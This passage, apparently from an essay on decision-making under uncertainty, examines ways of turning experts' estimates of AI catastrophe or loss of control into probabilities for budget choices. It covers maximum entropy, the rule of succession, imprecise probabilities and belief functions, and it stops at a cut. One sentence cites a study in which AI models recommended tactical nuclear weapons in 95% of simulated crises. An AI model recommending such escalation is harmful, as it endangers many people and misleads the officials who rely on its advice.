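The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. The medians for the hot Sunday were about 24% and 15%, closer together than before. In another scenario, participants read part of a recommendation letter for one of 100 applicants for 10 jobs. Those whose question suggested two outcomes gave her a median 70% chance of being hired, compared with 50% for those whose question drew attention to the whole pool. The wording had no clear effect on estimates about a share price, or on whether people chose a bet on that share over a guaranteed $10. So a list may change the numbers people state without changing what they would do, which is still a problem for an official who multiplies the stated number by a loss.

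Asking for lower and upper estimates doesn't avoid the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* finds that these also shift with the categories listed. Mentioning several examples within one question is safer than giving each its own line. Fox and Clemen found that naming likely winners inside a single category didn't raise its probability, but having people judge each one separately raised the total. An official who provides five boxes for different AI disasters and one for everything else should therefore expect a higher total probability of disaster than one who provides a single box for all disasters and one for everything else.

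### Maximum entropy

Indifference can't make use of an expert's partial knowledge. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) gives an example in which we know that a die has a one-third chance of showing 1 or 2, and a one-third chance of showing 2 or 3. The two events overlap, so indifference doesn't tell us how to combine them. In 1957 Jaynes proposed a rule that does. Among all the assignments that fit the known facts, choose the one with the greatest *entropy*:

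H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so the rule spreads probability as evenly as the facts allow. If those two facts are all we know about the die, the rule gives each face 1/6. If we know only the list of k possible outcomes, it gives each one 1/k.

A colleague, Graham Wallis, suggested a justification that doesn't mention entropy. Suppose someone throws 20 balls, each worth 5% of probability, blindly into equal-sized buckets, and starts again whenever the result contradicts a known fact. With two buckets, there are 184,756 ways to get ten balls in each, but only 20 ways to get exactly one ball in the bucket marked "catastrophe". As the balls become smaller and more numerous, the most common permitted result approaches the maximum-entropy assignment. The rule is therefore justified if the facts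 are reliable, if they are all we know, and if the buckets should be the same size, which is the partition problem again.

Suppose an expert gives only a 30% chance that nobody builds AI capable of taking control by 2050. With the list of four outcomes, maximum entropy divides the other 70% equally among the remaining three, so catastrophe gets about 23%. This use of the rule is reasonable if one accepts the list.

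The rule of choosing the most even assignment works badly with a range. The invented researcher accepted anything from 2% to 40%. With two outcomes, the most even assignment he allows is 40%, the closest he comes to 50%. An official who followed the rule would therefore take the top of the researcher's range as his estimate, and would buy Measure B because of it. With Hubinger's "more than 10%" and a list of twenty outcomes, an equal share would be 5%, so the rule gives the bottom of Hubinger's range instead.

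### Transformation groups

Jaynes also extended the argument from the three cups. Swapping labels is one change that can leave a problem exactly as it was, and changing the units of measurement is another. His method of *transformation groups* finds the changes that make no difference to what a person knows, then requires probabilities that make no difference either. Two results are in common use:

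- If shifting every value by the same amount changes nothing, the probability density is constant.
- If multiplying every value by the same factor changes nothing, the density is proportional to 1/x. The range from 1 to 10 then gets as much probability as the range from 10 to 100.

The 1/x rule solves some cube problems. If the sides are between 3 and 5 cm, the probability that a side is under 4 cm is log(4/3) / log(5/3), or 56%. Working in volumes multiplies both logarithms by three and gives the same answer. But the rule fails for van Fraassen's factory, whose cubes can be arbitrarily small. Infinitely many factors of ten lie between 0 and 2 cm, and if each gets an equal probability, the total can't be 1. The method is justified only if the change leaves the person's information as it was, and the 1/x rule also needs limits that come from somewhere else.

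A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but methods differ in how they spread belief across that range. Jaynes's argument gives a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which concentrates belief near 0 and 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys used the square root of that expression, which concentrates it less. Laplace spread belief evenly. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of Jaynes's posthumous textbook, calls turning prior information into a unique probability "the as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

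### Converting "1% to 99%"

Hinton's wide interval has lower and upper limits, so these methods can turn it into a single number. The calculation that follows is not Hinton's reasoning, and he has never said how he would spread his belief over the interval.

The number to calculate is the mean, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. If an official spreads her belief evenly from 1% to 99%, the mean is 50%. If she spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the probability, every doubling gets the same weight, so 1% to 2% counts for as much as 40% to 80%. The formulas are then:

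mean = (0.99 − 0.01) / ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 21%

median = √(0.01 × 0.99) = 10%

The median matches the figure that Hinton accepted on *Newsnight*, but this is a coincidence, not evidence that he thinks about probability on a logarithmic scale. The median is also the wrong number to multiply by the loss, because it ignores how high the probabilities are in the upper half of the range.

| Range | Even over probability, mean | Even over logarithm, mean | Even over logarithm, median |
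|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 1% to 99% | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| Invented researcher, 2% to 40% | 21% | 13% | 9% |
| Hinton, 10% to 20% | 15% | 14% | 14% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the narrow range, but it more than doubles the answer for the wide one. Measure A is worth buying either way. B is clearly worth buying at 50%, but at 21% it saves a little over 21 units for a cost of 20. That small margin depends on limits that Hinton gave loosely in an interview. If he had said "90%" instead of "99%", the logarithmic mean would be just under 20%, and if he had said "half a per cent" instead of "1%", it would be 19%. In both cases the government should reject B.

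Using the logarithm of the probability of catastrophe also biases the estimate towards safety. Hinton's interval implies that the probability of avoiding catastrophe is between 1% and 99% too. If the official instead spreads her belief evenly over the logarithm of that probability, its mean is 21%, which puts catastrophe at 79%. Jaynes's and Jeffreys's formulas both give 50% over this interval because they treat an event and its opposite alike. She therefore needs a reason to use the logarithmic scale for catastrophe rather than survival. One reason is that informed people who disagree about catastrophe often disagree by large factors at the low end, as the experts and superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. But that is evidence about AI risk, or at least about opinions on it, so someone who uses it is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

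### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* estimates the chance of an event from its record, even if it has never happened. If it has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that the chance is the same in every trial and that, before the first trial, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. These assumptions have the same effect as adding one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. If the event has not occurred in n trials, the probability that it occurs at least once in the next m is m / (n + m + 1).

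AI became a field of research in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a trial, there have been 70 without a catastrophe, and the probability of one in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. An official might object that nothing before the large language models of the 2020s could have harmed humanity. If she counts from 2020, there have been only six trials, and the probability is 10/17, or about 59%. The threshold for buying B falls between these two figures, and B is worth buying if she starts counting after 1987. She would reject A only if she started before about 1037.

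The rule is justified if the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that only the number of occurrences matters, not their order. *The Principles of Probability* shows that exchangeability is a special case of indifference. Here it means having no reason to think one year more dangerous than another. Few people who have thought about AI would accept that. Hinton and Hubinger expect the danger to come from systems more capable than any that exist, so for them seventy quiet years with weaker systems are little evidence about the next ten.

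For extinction, the clean record is also weaker evidence than the rule assumes, and perhaps no evidence at all, because anyone alive to check it will find no extinctions, however large the risk was. If an official discards the record, no trials are left, and the formula again gives the 91% that came from spreading belief evenly over the yearly risk. The objection is weaker for a permanent loss of control, which people could survive and notice.

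These defects suggest that 12% is too low, but the imaginary occurrence suggests that it is too high, because it is the only catastrophe in the calculation and accounts for the entire 12%. Jeffreys's formula in effect adds half an occurrence and gives about 6% for the decade. Jaynes's formula adds none and gives zero when no catastrophe has occurred.

### Stating a rule or inventing information

An official who declines a measure is still acting on some probability. The case for using such rules is that they put that probability in writing, where a critic can dispute the list of four outcomes behind it. She couldn't dispute an impression the official formed while watching an interview. A stated rule also leads two officials with the same information to the same number, which is what Jaynes wanted from it.

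Norton's objection is that the rules manufacture information. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) sets out his argument that a uniform distribution fails three tests that any representation of ignorance should pass:

- **Redescription.** Ignorance shouldn't change when someone describes the same possibilities differently, as it does in the cube factory.
- **Negation.** Someone who knows nothing about whether a catastrophe will happen knows just as little about whether it won't. The list of four outcomes gives 25% to one and 75% to the other.
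- **Non-additivity.** Someone who knows nothing about any of the four outcomes also knows nothing about whether one of the first three will happen. But probabilities add up, so she has to be 75% confident that one will.

A 50–50 split between two outcomes passes the test of negation but fails the test of redescription, because listing more outcomes changes the probabilities. Once the number is in a budget calculation, a 25% that came from an even split among four outcomes looks the same as a 25% based on years of data.

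Norton is right that none of these numbers represents what the expert knows. That doesn't rule out using one, because an official needs the number to make a choice, not to describe the expert's mind. But the case for stated rules shows only that she needs some number, not that she needs this one. A stated rule can even hide a choice made to favour one side. A supporter of Measure B can choose two outcomes, an opponent can choose six steps, and both can say they followed a recognised procedure. Writing down the rule exposes this only if the official also writes down what the other choices would have given.

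### Which choices can be defended

Giving catastrophe a 50% probability because there are two outcomes is not defensible. The principle of indifference is for people with no relevant evidence, and anyone this familiar with the debate has some, including forecasts from several groups that put the risk much lower. Assigning one half to each of six steps also ignores the evidence. Carlsmith had reasons for the probability he gave each step, and his result was three times what one half per step gives. A list of four outcomes is slightly better if it follows how the danger is supposed to arise and the official fixes the list before she sees what it implies for her budget.

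The rule of succession is worth using as a rough check on catastrophes that would leave witnesses, with the count starting in 1956. Starting in 2020 leaves so few trials that Laplace's starting assumption determines the result almost entirely. When an expert has given only limits, the logarithmic mean is probably the best single number, because it uses what he said and fits how forecasters disagree. However, it is sensitive to those limits.

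Whichever she chooses, the official can report it along with the change that would reverse each decision:

| Rule and choice | Probability | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, four outcomes | 25% | Buy, unless the list has more than 100 outcomes | Buy, unless it has more than five |
| Six steps at one half each | 1.6% | Buy, unless there are seven or more steps | Reject, unless there are only one or two |
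| Logarithmic mean of 1% to 99% | 21% | Buy, unless the lower limit is below about 1 in 10⁴³ | Buy, unless the upper limit is 90% or less |
| Rule of succession from 1956 | 12% | Buy, unless the count starts before about 1037 | Reject, unless it starts after 1987 |

The case for A is fragile only in the six-step calculation, which is the least justified and where one more step would reverse the result. In the other calculations, reversing it would take a list, a limit or a starting date that hardly anyone would propose. For B, small and reasonable changes reverse the answer in almost every row. If the official uses one of these rules to recommend B, she should say that her choice of rule determined the recommendation.

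## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

An official who converts Hinton's "1% to 99%" into 21% will buy Measure B, while one who uses slightly different limits and gets 19% will reject it. Hinton gave neither number, and an official can avoid choosing between them by keeping his range and working out what follows from the whole of it. The two main theories for doing this are *imprecise probability*, which uses a set of probabilities in place of one, and *belief functions*, which split a person's certainty into a part for a claim, a part against it and a part assigned to ignorance.

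### Sets of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has one exact probability for every claim, and the person whose opinion the committee represents believes only what all the members agree on. The *lower probability* of a claim is the lowest figure on the committee, and the *upper probability* is the highest. The invented researcher settled on 2% to 40%, so those are his lower and upper probabilities for catastrophe. A member who gives catastrophe 2% gives its absence 98%, and one who gives it 40% gives its absence 60%. The limits for "no catastrophe" are therefore 60% and 98%. In general:

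upper probability of a claim = 1 − lower probability of its denial

Exact numbers can also lead to a range. Suppose an expert is sure of two figures: a 60% chance that AI capable of taking control exists by 2050, and a 50% chance that nobody has a reliable way to control such systems by then. She has no idea how the two are related. If their probabilities are p and q, the probability of both lies between these limits:

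max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q)

Here the range is 10% to 50%. Multiplying the figures gives 30%, which assumes that progress in building the systems is unrelated to progress in controlling them. If these two conditions were enough for a catastrophe, Measure B would be worth buying at 30% but not at 10%, so the decision would depend on that assumption.

### Buying and selling prices

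The mathematician Bruno de Finetti related probabilities to bets. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if AI capable of taking control exists by the end of 2050. If someone would buy it at any price up to £70 and sell it at any price above that, her probability is 70%. This assumes that a person who won't buy at a given price must be willing to sell at it. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a theory of statistics that lets a person's highest buying price differ from her lowest selling price. In Walley's interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, the lower probability corresponds to the highest price she would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability to the lowest price at which she would sell it.

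The hypothetical researcher accepted any probability from 50% to 90% for this event. He would buy the ticket for £50 or less and sell it for £90 or more. At £70 he would do neither, which is roughly what most people mean by suspending judgement. Someone with a single probability can't do this, because she would find at least one side of the bet acceptable at any price.

The prices still have to be consistent with each other. If he would pay £60 for this ticket and £50 for the opposite one, he could spend £110 on a pair that pays exactly £100. Walley's conditions rule that out. Buying prices that satisfy them always match the lower probabilities of some set, so the committee and the prices are two ways to describe much the same thing. Elga argues that someone with two prices can be led into other bad bets, but that is a question about how to make decisions with a range.

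### The case for a range when evidence is thin

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much there is). Suppose we have watched one coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and have never seen a second coin tossed. If we use a single number for the probability of heads, both coins get 50%. If we use ranges, the first coin gets exactly 50% and the second gets 0 to 100%. In a passage that Elga quotes, Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

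Joyce thinks we are sometimes required to use a range, while other defenders of ranges only allow it. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani illustrates Joyce's view with a coin. If all we know is that the coin's chance of heads is between 20% and 80%, our credence in heads has to cover that whole range. But if we also know that someone drew the coin at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails, our credence may be 50%. On this view, an official who wants to take the middle of an expert's range needs a similar reason to think that the expert is as likely to be too high as too low.

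This kind of agnosticism isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, wrote that refusing to settle on a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one. Levi's description fits Hassabis, who has thought about the question.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin give an example in which the same probability describes three different states of knowledge. In one tennis match, we know that the players are evenly matched. In another, we have never heard of either player. In a third, we know that one player is far better, but not which. The natural single probability that the first server wins is 50% in all three. An interval doesn't fully describe the third match either, because "5% to 95%" leaves out that we think 50% is wrong. Anyone who believes that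 controlling advanced AI will turn out to be either easy or hopeless has the same kind of opinion, and an official who asks only for the lowest and highest probabilities won't discover it.

Ranges also avoid a problem with the rules for ignorance, which give different probabilities when someone describes the same facts differently, as in van Fraassen's cube factory. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, counts agnosticism among the things that single-probability models handle badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Chandler with an argument that no single probability can avoid the problem. The set of all possible probabilities gives a range of 0 to 100% however the facts are described. It also passes Norton's three tests for representing ignorance, since catastrophe, its denial and every combination of outcomes get the same range. Bradley (2022), in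 *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, uses sets of probabilities to solve the factory puzzle.

But a range of 0 to 100% doesn't settle anything about either measure. Such ranges may also fail to narrow in response to evidence, a problem Vallinder discusses in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. A range is useful only if it excludes some probabilities, and excluding them takes evidence or argument. The invented researcher could give a range of 2% to 40% only because he had views about three separate steps.

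People who prefer single probabilities can reasonably answer that the two coins differ in *resilience*, which is how little a probability moves when new evidence arrives. One more head should hardly change our 50% for the coin with a hundred tosses, but it should change our 50% for the untested coin a good deal. Resilience captures the difference in weight between the two probabilities. It doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin, though it isn't obvious that anyone should have that preference.

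The width of a range also doesn't reliably measure how much evidence there is. If two equally trustworthy witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, we have plenty of evidence and a wide range. AI catastrophe is partly like this. Hinton and LeCun both know a great deal about neural networks, and an official who put their views into one set would get a wide range as much from conflict as from ignorance. *Inference Policies* (Lehner, 1989), which discusses computer systems built on expert knowledge, points out an advantage of using a range when experts disagree, which is that an interval can express what they have in common and no single number can.

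### Whether the endpoints are arbitrary too

If "10%" is falsely precise, then "2% to 40%" seems to be too, because it has two exact endpoints. Carr (2019) argues that ranges face the same complaint about arbitrariness that motivated them, and proposes that people instead be uncertain about what they ought to believe. Using a set of possible ranges doesn't avoid the problem, because that set would need limits too. Weighting each probability in the range and averaging them would produce a single number again.

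Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Most of us would find that silly. Clifton concludes that nearly everyone accepts some imprecision and that we can only argue about how much. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the friend might have an exact credence that she can't identify to eight digits. Her report would then be silly, but her belief wouldn't be. The distinction hardly matters for an official, who has only the reports to work with.

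A range can be less arbitrary than a single number, even if it is still somewhat arbitrary. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone who gives 45% to 65% to the claim that pausing AI development would reduce existential risk. She could as easily have said 42% to 66%. Small changes like this don't affect the views that the range expresses, which are that she can't say whether a pause is more likely to help than not, and that she would need stronger evidence to conclude that it probably wouldn't help than to conclude that it probably would.

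DiGiovanni also explains why taking the midpoint of the range doesn't remove the difficulty. The midpoint of 2% to 40% is 21%. But the researcher got that range by combining ranges for three steps, and their midpoints, 70%, 47.5% and 40%, multiply to about 13%. Both methods are even-handed, but their results fall on opposite sides of B's threshold.

There is also a practical reply, based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison of models of belief with models in physics. Anyone predicting the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. Similarly, we should use a range where a single number loses something we need, but add no further detail. Lyon (2017) goes further, using sets with blurred edges and adding a best guess to the range. This would suit Hinton, who favours one part of a wide range.

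The researcher's exact limits don't matter for Measures A and B. With any lower limit between 1% and 20% and any upper limit above 20%, A would still be worth buying and B would still be undecided. If an official instead picked one number from his range, her choice of number would determine whether B was worth buying. The objection is serious only when a limit is close to a threshold. If he had said "0.8% to 40%", she would need to ask him how sure he was that the lower limit wasn't 1.2%.

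### Belief functions and the half-seen die

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes using them for AI.

Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? One in three of the sides we have seen has a star, so we might say 1/3. But only one side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. And since only two sides are certainly blank, as many as four could have stars. Lohn uses two terms for the last two figures:

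- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, here 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.

A triplet records certainty for a claim, certainty against it, and ignorance. The three parts add up to 1, and for the die they are (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief is the first part, and plausibility is the first plus the third. When there is no ignorance, belief and plausibility both equal an ordinary probability.

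Here the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it are separate quantities, whereas in ordinary probability 17% for a star would mean 83% against. Mahtani illustrates this with a friend who says that it will snow in London on New Year's Day and who is reliable in 60% of such cases. We then have a belief of 0.6 that it will snow and, with no other evidence, a belief of 0 that it won't. In the other 40% of cases, the friend's word is not evidence either way.

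Belief functions are closely related to ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of probabilities. For the die, that set contains the chances of a star that we can't rule out, from one in six to four in six. The theories differ on how to combine evidence, and Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may stop working as limits on a probability when the sources conflict.

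Lohn thinks ignorance matters far more than randomness for AI catastrophe. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency describes randomness, like the roll of a die. How far a government would defer to such a recommendation is more a matter of ignorance, like not having seen some of the die's sides.

### Two more questions for the expert

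Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur and, separately, how certain they are that it won't. Better still, policymakers could ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

The answers can distinguish opinions that sound identical. An expert who says "25%" might know enough to be fairly sure there will be no catastrophe (0.25, 0.75, 0). She might have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it (0.25, 0, 0.75). She might even know almost nothing, with the little she knows pointing mostly to safety (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which Lohn's method of converting triplets to probabilities turns into 25%. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case, 100% in the second and 99.7% in the third.

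The wording needs care, however, because someone whose credence is 10% may well answer "10%" when asked how certain she is that catastrophe will occur. That is how people talk. Asking about the strength of evidence is clearer, but the answers lack a scale. With Mahtani's friend, 0.6 stands for how often the friend is right. Nobody knows how often arguments about superintelligence are right, so it is hard to say how an expert's claim would differ if she answered 0.2 instead of 0.3. Lohn concedes that these answers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them. The brief defends them mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk, and treats accuracy as secondary. That seems right, because an expert who says "I have one good argument for it, none against it, and I'm ignorant of most of what matters" is giving useful information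 even if the numbers attached to it are rough.

### Combining two experts

Lohn gives an example with two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. The result depends on what each expert thinks about the remaining 85% or 80%.

Suppose first that the rest is ignorance, so the triplets are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). Each expert has some reason to expect catastrophe and no reason to expect safety. If their evidence is independent, the probability that neither has evidence that establishes catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined belief is the remaining 0.32, and the plausibility is 1. The combined belief is higher than either expert's figure because it draws on two independent reasons to expect catastrophe.

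Now suppose that the rest is certainty of safety, so that the triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). Multiplying each part of one by each part of the other gives:

- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both for safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- one for each: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

The 0.29 is conflict, since catastrophe can't both happen and not happen. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

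An analyst can also discount experts she doesn't fully trust. If she considers each of them 30% reliable, she multiplies the first two parts of each triplet by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). There is now little conflict, and the two rules nearly agree. Treating belief and plausibility as limits on the probability, despite Lohn's warning, gives these decisions:

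| What the official assumes about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% | Buy | Buy |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% | Buy | Reject |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% | Buy | Open |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% | Buy | Open |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% | Buy | Open |

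So "15%" and "20%" can justify buying B, rejecting it or leaving the decision open. The official can ask the experts what they think about the rest, which is a good argument for Lohn's second question, but she can't ask them which rule is correct.

### Independence

Both rules multiply the experts' numbers together, which, as Lohn says, is right only if their evidence is independent. When it isn't, the error can be large. If ten experts each assign 20% to catastrophe and leave the other 80% as ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they instead assign the other 80% to safety, each expert divides the odds of catastrophe by four, and Dempster's rule gives about one in a million. But if all ten had read the same papers and drawn the same conclusion, the sensible answer would still be 20%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers, so neither rule suits a survey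 of them.

For experts who judge the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which takes a geometric average of their figures and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pooling the two discounted experts' triplets this way gives about (0.052, 0.248, 0.7), which lies between them. Lohn says that this method, unlike plain averaging, has a property called *external Bayesianity*. A pooling method has this property if, when new evidence arrives whose force everyone agrees on, the experts get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. Lohn's brief incorrectly explains the term as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter.

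Suppose one expert says 2%, another says 40%, and both learn something that triples the odds of catastrophe. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives 26% whether they pool or update first. Plain averaging gives 44% if they pool first and 36% if they update first, but it does pass the test that Lohn describes. Expert 3 gets half the weight whether experts 1 and 2 average their figures and then average the result with expert 3's, or each average with expert 3 and then with each other.

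### Zadeh's paradox and Pearl's criticism

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give very poor results when sources conflict. In his example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the tumour up to 100%, although both doctors considered it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves belief in the tumour at 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

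Dempster's defenders can answer that the doctors' own statements caused this result. Each ruled out the other's diagnosis completely, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. If each doctor instead moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour about 1.5%, which is reasonable. An official can guard against the problem by never recording zero ignorance for an expert, least of all for one who says that nobody knows.

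The paradox arises only with three or more outcomes, but even with two, a very confident expert can outweigh the others. If the official reads Yampolskiy's 99.99% as (0.9999, 0.0001, 0) and combines it with another expert's (0.01, 0.99, 0), Dempster's rule gives 99%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a deeper criticism, that a belief function measures how probable it is that the evidence proves a claim, not how probable the claim is. The difference matters when someone reasons by cases. An expert might have a belief of 0.1 that catastrophe follows if companies race to build superintelligence, and the same belief that it follows if they don't. Companies will either race or not, so the probability of catastrophe should be about 10%. But when these two rules are encoded in the usual way, the evidence proves catastrophe only if both hold, so the combined belief is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That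 equals A's threshold, when it should be ten times as high. A defender could say that if the same argument supports both rules, the expert should enter it once, as direct evidence for catastrophe, and get 0.1. That works, but only if the official notices the problem first.

Lohn quotes Pearl's concession that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl goes on to argue in his 1990 paper that the available methods for combining evidence can't use that richness when someone has to make a decision. Both points apply to the brief, since its triplet is a good way to record what an expert said, but the rules for combining triplets are much less trustworthy.

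### Getting back to a single probability

If an official needs one number for the expected loss, she has to convert the triplet. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out:

probability = for / (for + against)

For the die, this formula gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3. But it fails for the highly uncertain experts it should help with. An expert with a little evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance has the triplet (0.2, 0, 0.8), and the formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. For a wholly ignorant expert, the triplet is (0, 0, 1) and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

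Philippe Smets, who worked on belief functions, proposed keeping the triplet for reasoning and converting it only when it is time to act. Smets's *pignistic* rule, from the Latin for a stake in a bet, splits ignorance evenly among the outcomes. With two outcomes:

probability = for + ignorance / 2

| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Smets's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 33% | 42% |
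| No ignorance (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 20% | 20% |
| The same expert, 30% reliable (0.06, 0.24, 0.7) | 20% | 41% |
| Some evidence for, none against (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 100% | 60% |
| Almost pure ignorance (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 25% | About 50% |
| Pure ignorance (0, 0, 1) | Undefined | 50% |

Smets's rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the outcomes are listed. For a wholly ignorant expert, it gives catastrophe a probability of 25% with the earlier list of four outcomes, instead of 50% with two. The rule can also make a measure look better because the official trusts the expert less. If an expert says 20% with no ignorance, Measure B breaks even. If the official then decides that he is only 30% reliable, the rule raises his figure to 41%, and B looks well worth adopting. Lohn's formula has the opposite defect, since it gives 20% however little she trusts him.

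The choice of rule can also create or remove a disagreement. In a study that Lohn cites, a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, which is 250 times lower. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, with triplets of (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) for the concerned and (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) for the sceptics. They would differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. But Smets's rule turns the same triplets into 50% and 25%, a factor of two. By that rule the sceptics should buy Measure B, a conclusion that no sceptic who said 0.1% would accept.

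The two conversions differ only in what they assume about the part nobody knows. Both fit one formula, in which b is the probability of catastrophe within that part:

probability = for + b × ignorance

Smets sets b at one half. Lohn's formula in effect sets b to the proportion in the known part, as if a third of the die's unseen sides had stars because a third of the seen ones do. This is sensible if we saw the sides at random, but less so for AI, because the systems people have studied may be a poor sample of future ones.

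An official can instead set b to the probability she would use if she had never heard from this expert. Suppose that is 5%. For the expert who says 20% and is 30% reliable, she gets 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 9.5%. The less she trusts him, the closer her result is to 5%. For the almost wholly ignorant expert, she gets 5.1%.

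## Treating "I don't know" as evidence and combining it with other experts' views

An official who would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% without hearing from an expert may have to change that figure if the expert says he doesn't know. If researchers had found strong reasons to think advanced AI safe, or to expect disaster, the expert would probably have heard of them and mentioned them. His "I don't know" is therefore evidence about what his field has found, and the official can learn from it without becoming agnostic herself. Molinari's PhD thesis, *Deference Principles for Imprecise Probabilities*, discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Kevin Dorst that when two equally rational people share the same evidence, each can treat the other's opinion as a clue to what that evidence supports.

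### Updating on the answer

Suppose the field is in one of three conditions, with these invented figures:

| State of the field | Risk of catastrophe | Chance that an expert says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong grounds for safety | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| No strong grounds either way | 10% | 0.7 |
| Strong grounds for danger | 60% | 0.1 |

An optimist gives these conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, so her estimate of the overall risk is 1.6%. When an expert tells her he doesn't know, she multiplies each probability by the chance of hearing that answer under that condition, which gives 0.09, 0.063 and 0.001. Dividing by their sum, 0.154, gives new probabilities of about 58%, 41% and 0.6%, which raises her estimate of the overall risk to 4.5%.

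A pessimist with the optimist's probabilities in reverse order moves the other way, from 55% to 39%. A sceptic who assigns a probability of 0.97 to strong grounds for safety and 0.03 to no strong grounds starts at 0.4%, close to the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament. The last column assumes that a second expert independently says the same thing.

| Listener | Before | After one "I don't know" | After two |
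|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimist | 1.6% | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| Pessimist | 55% | 39% | 18% |

One agnostic expert is enough to raise the sceptic's probability above Measure A's threshold of 1%, and two are enough to lower the pessimist's below Measure B's threshold of 20%. An expert's agnosticism is therefore a reason for a complacent listener to take more precaution and for an already alarmed one to take less.

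All three listeners are moving towards 10%, the risk assumed for a field with no strong grounds. The expert's answer doesn't show that 10% is the right figure. If the assumed risk were 2%, the optimist would start at 0.9% and rise only to 1.3%. The listener has to get the assumed risk from somewhere else, such as a range the expert is willing to defend or the views of people who do give numbers.

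### Reticence, fashion and who is asked

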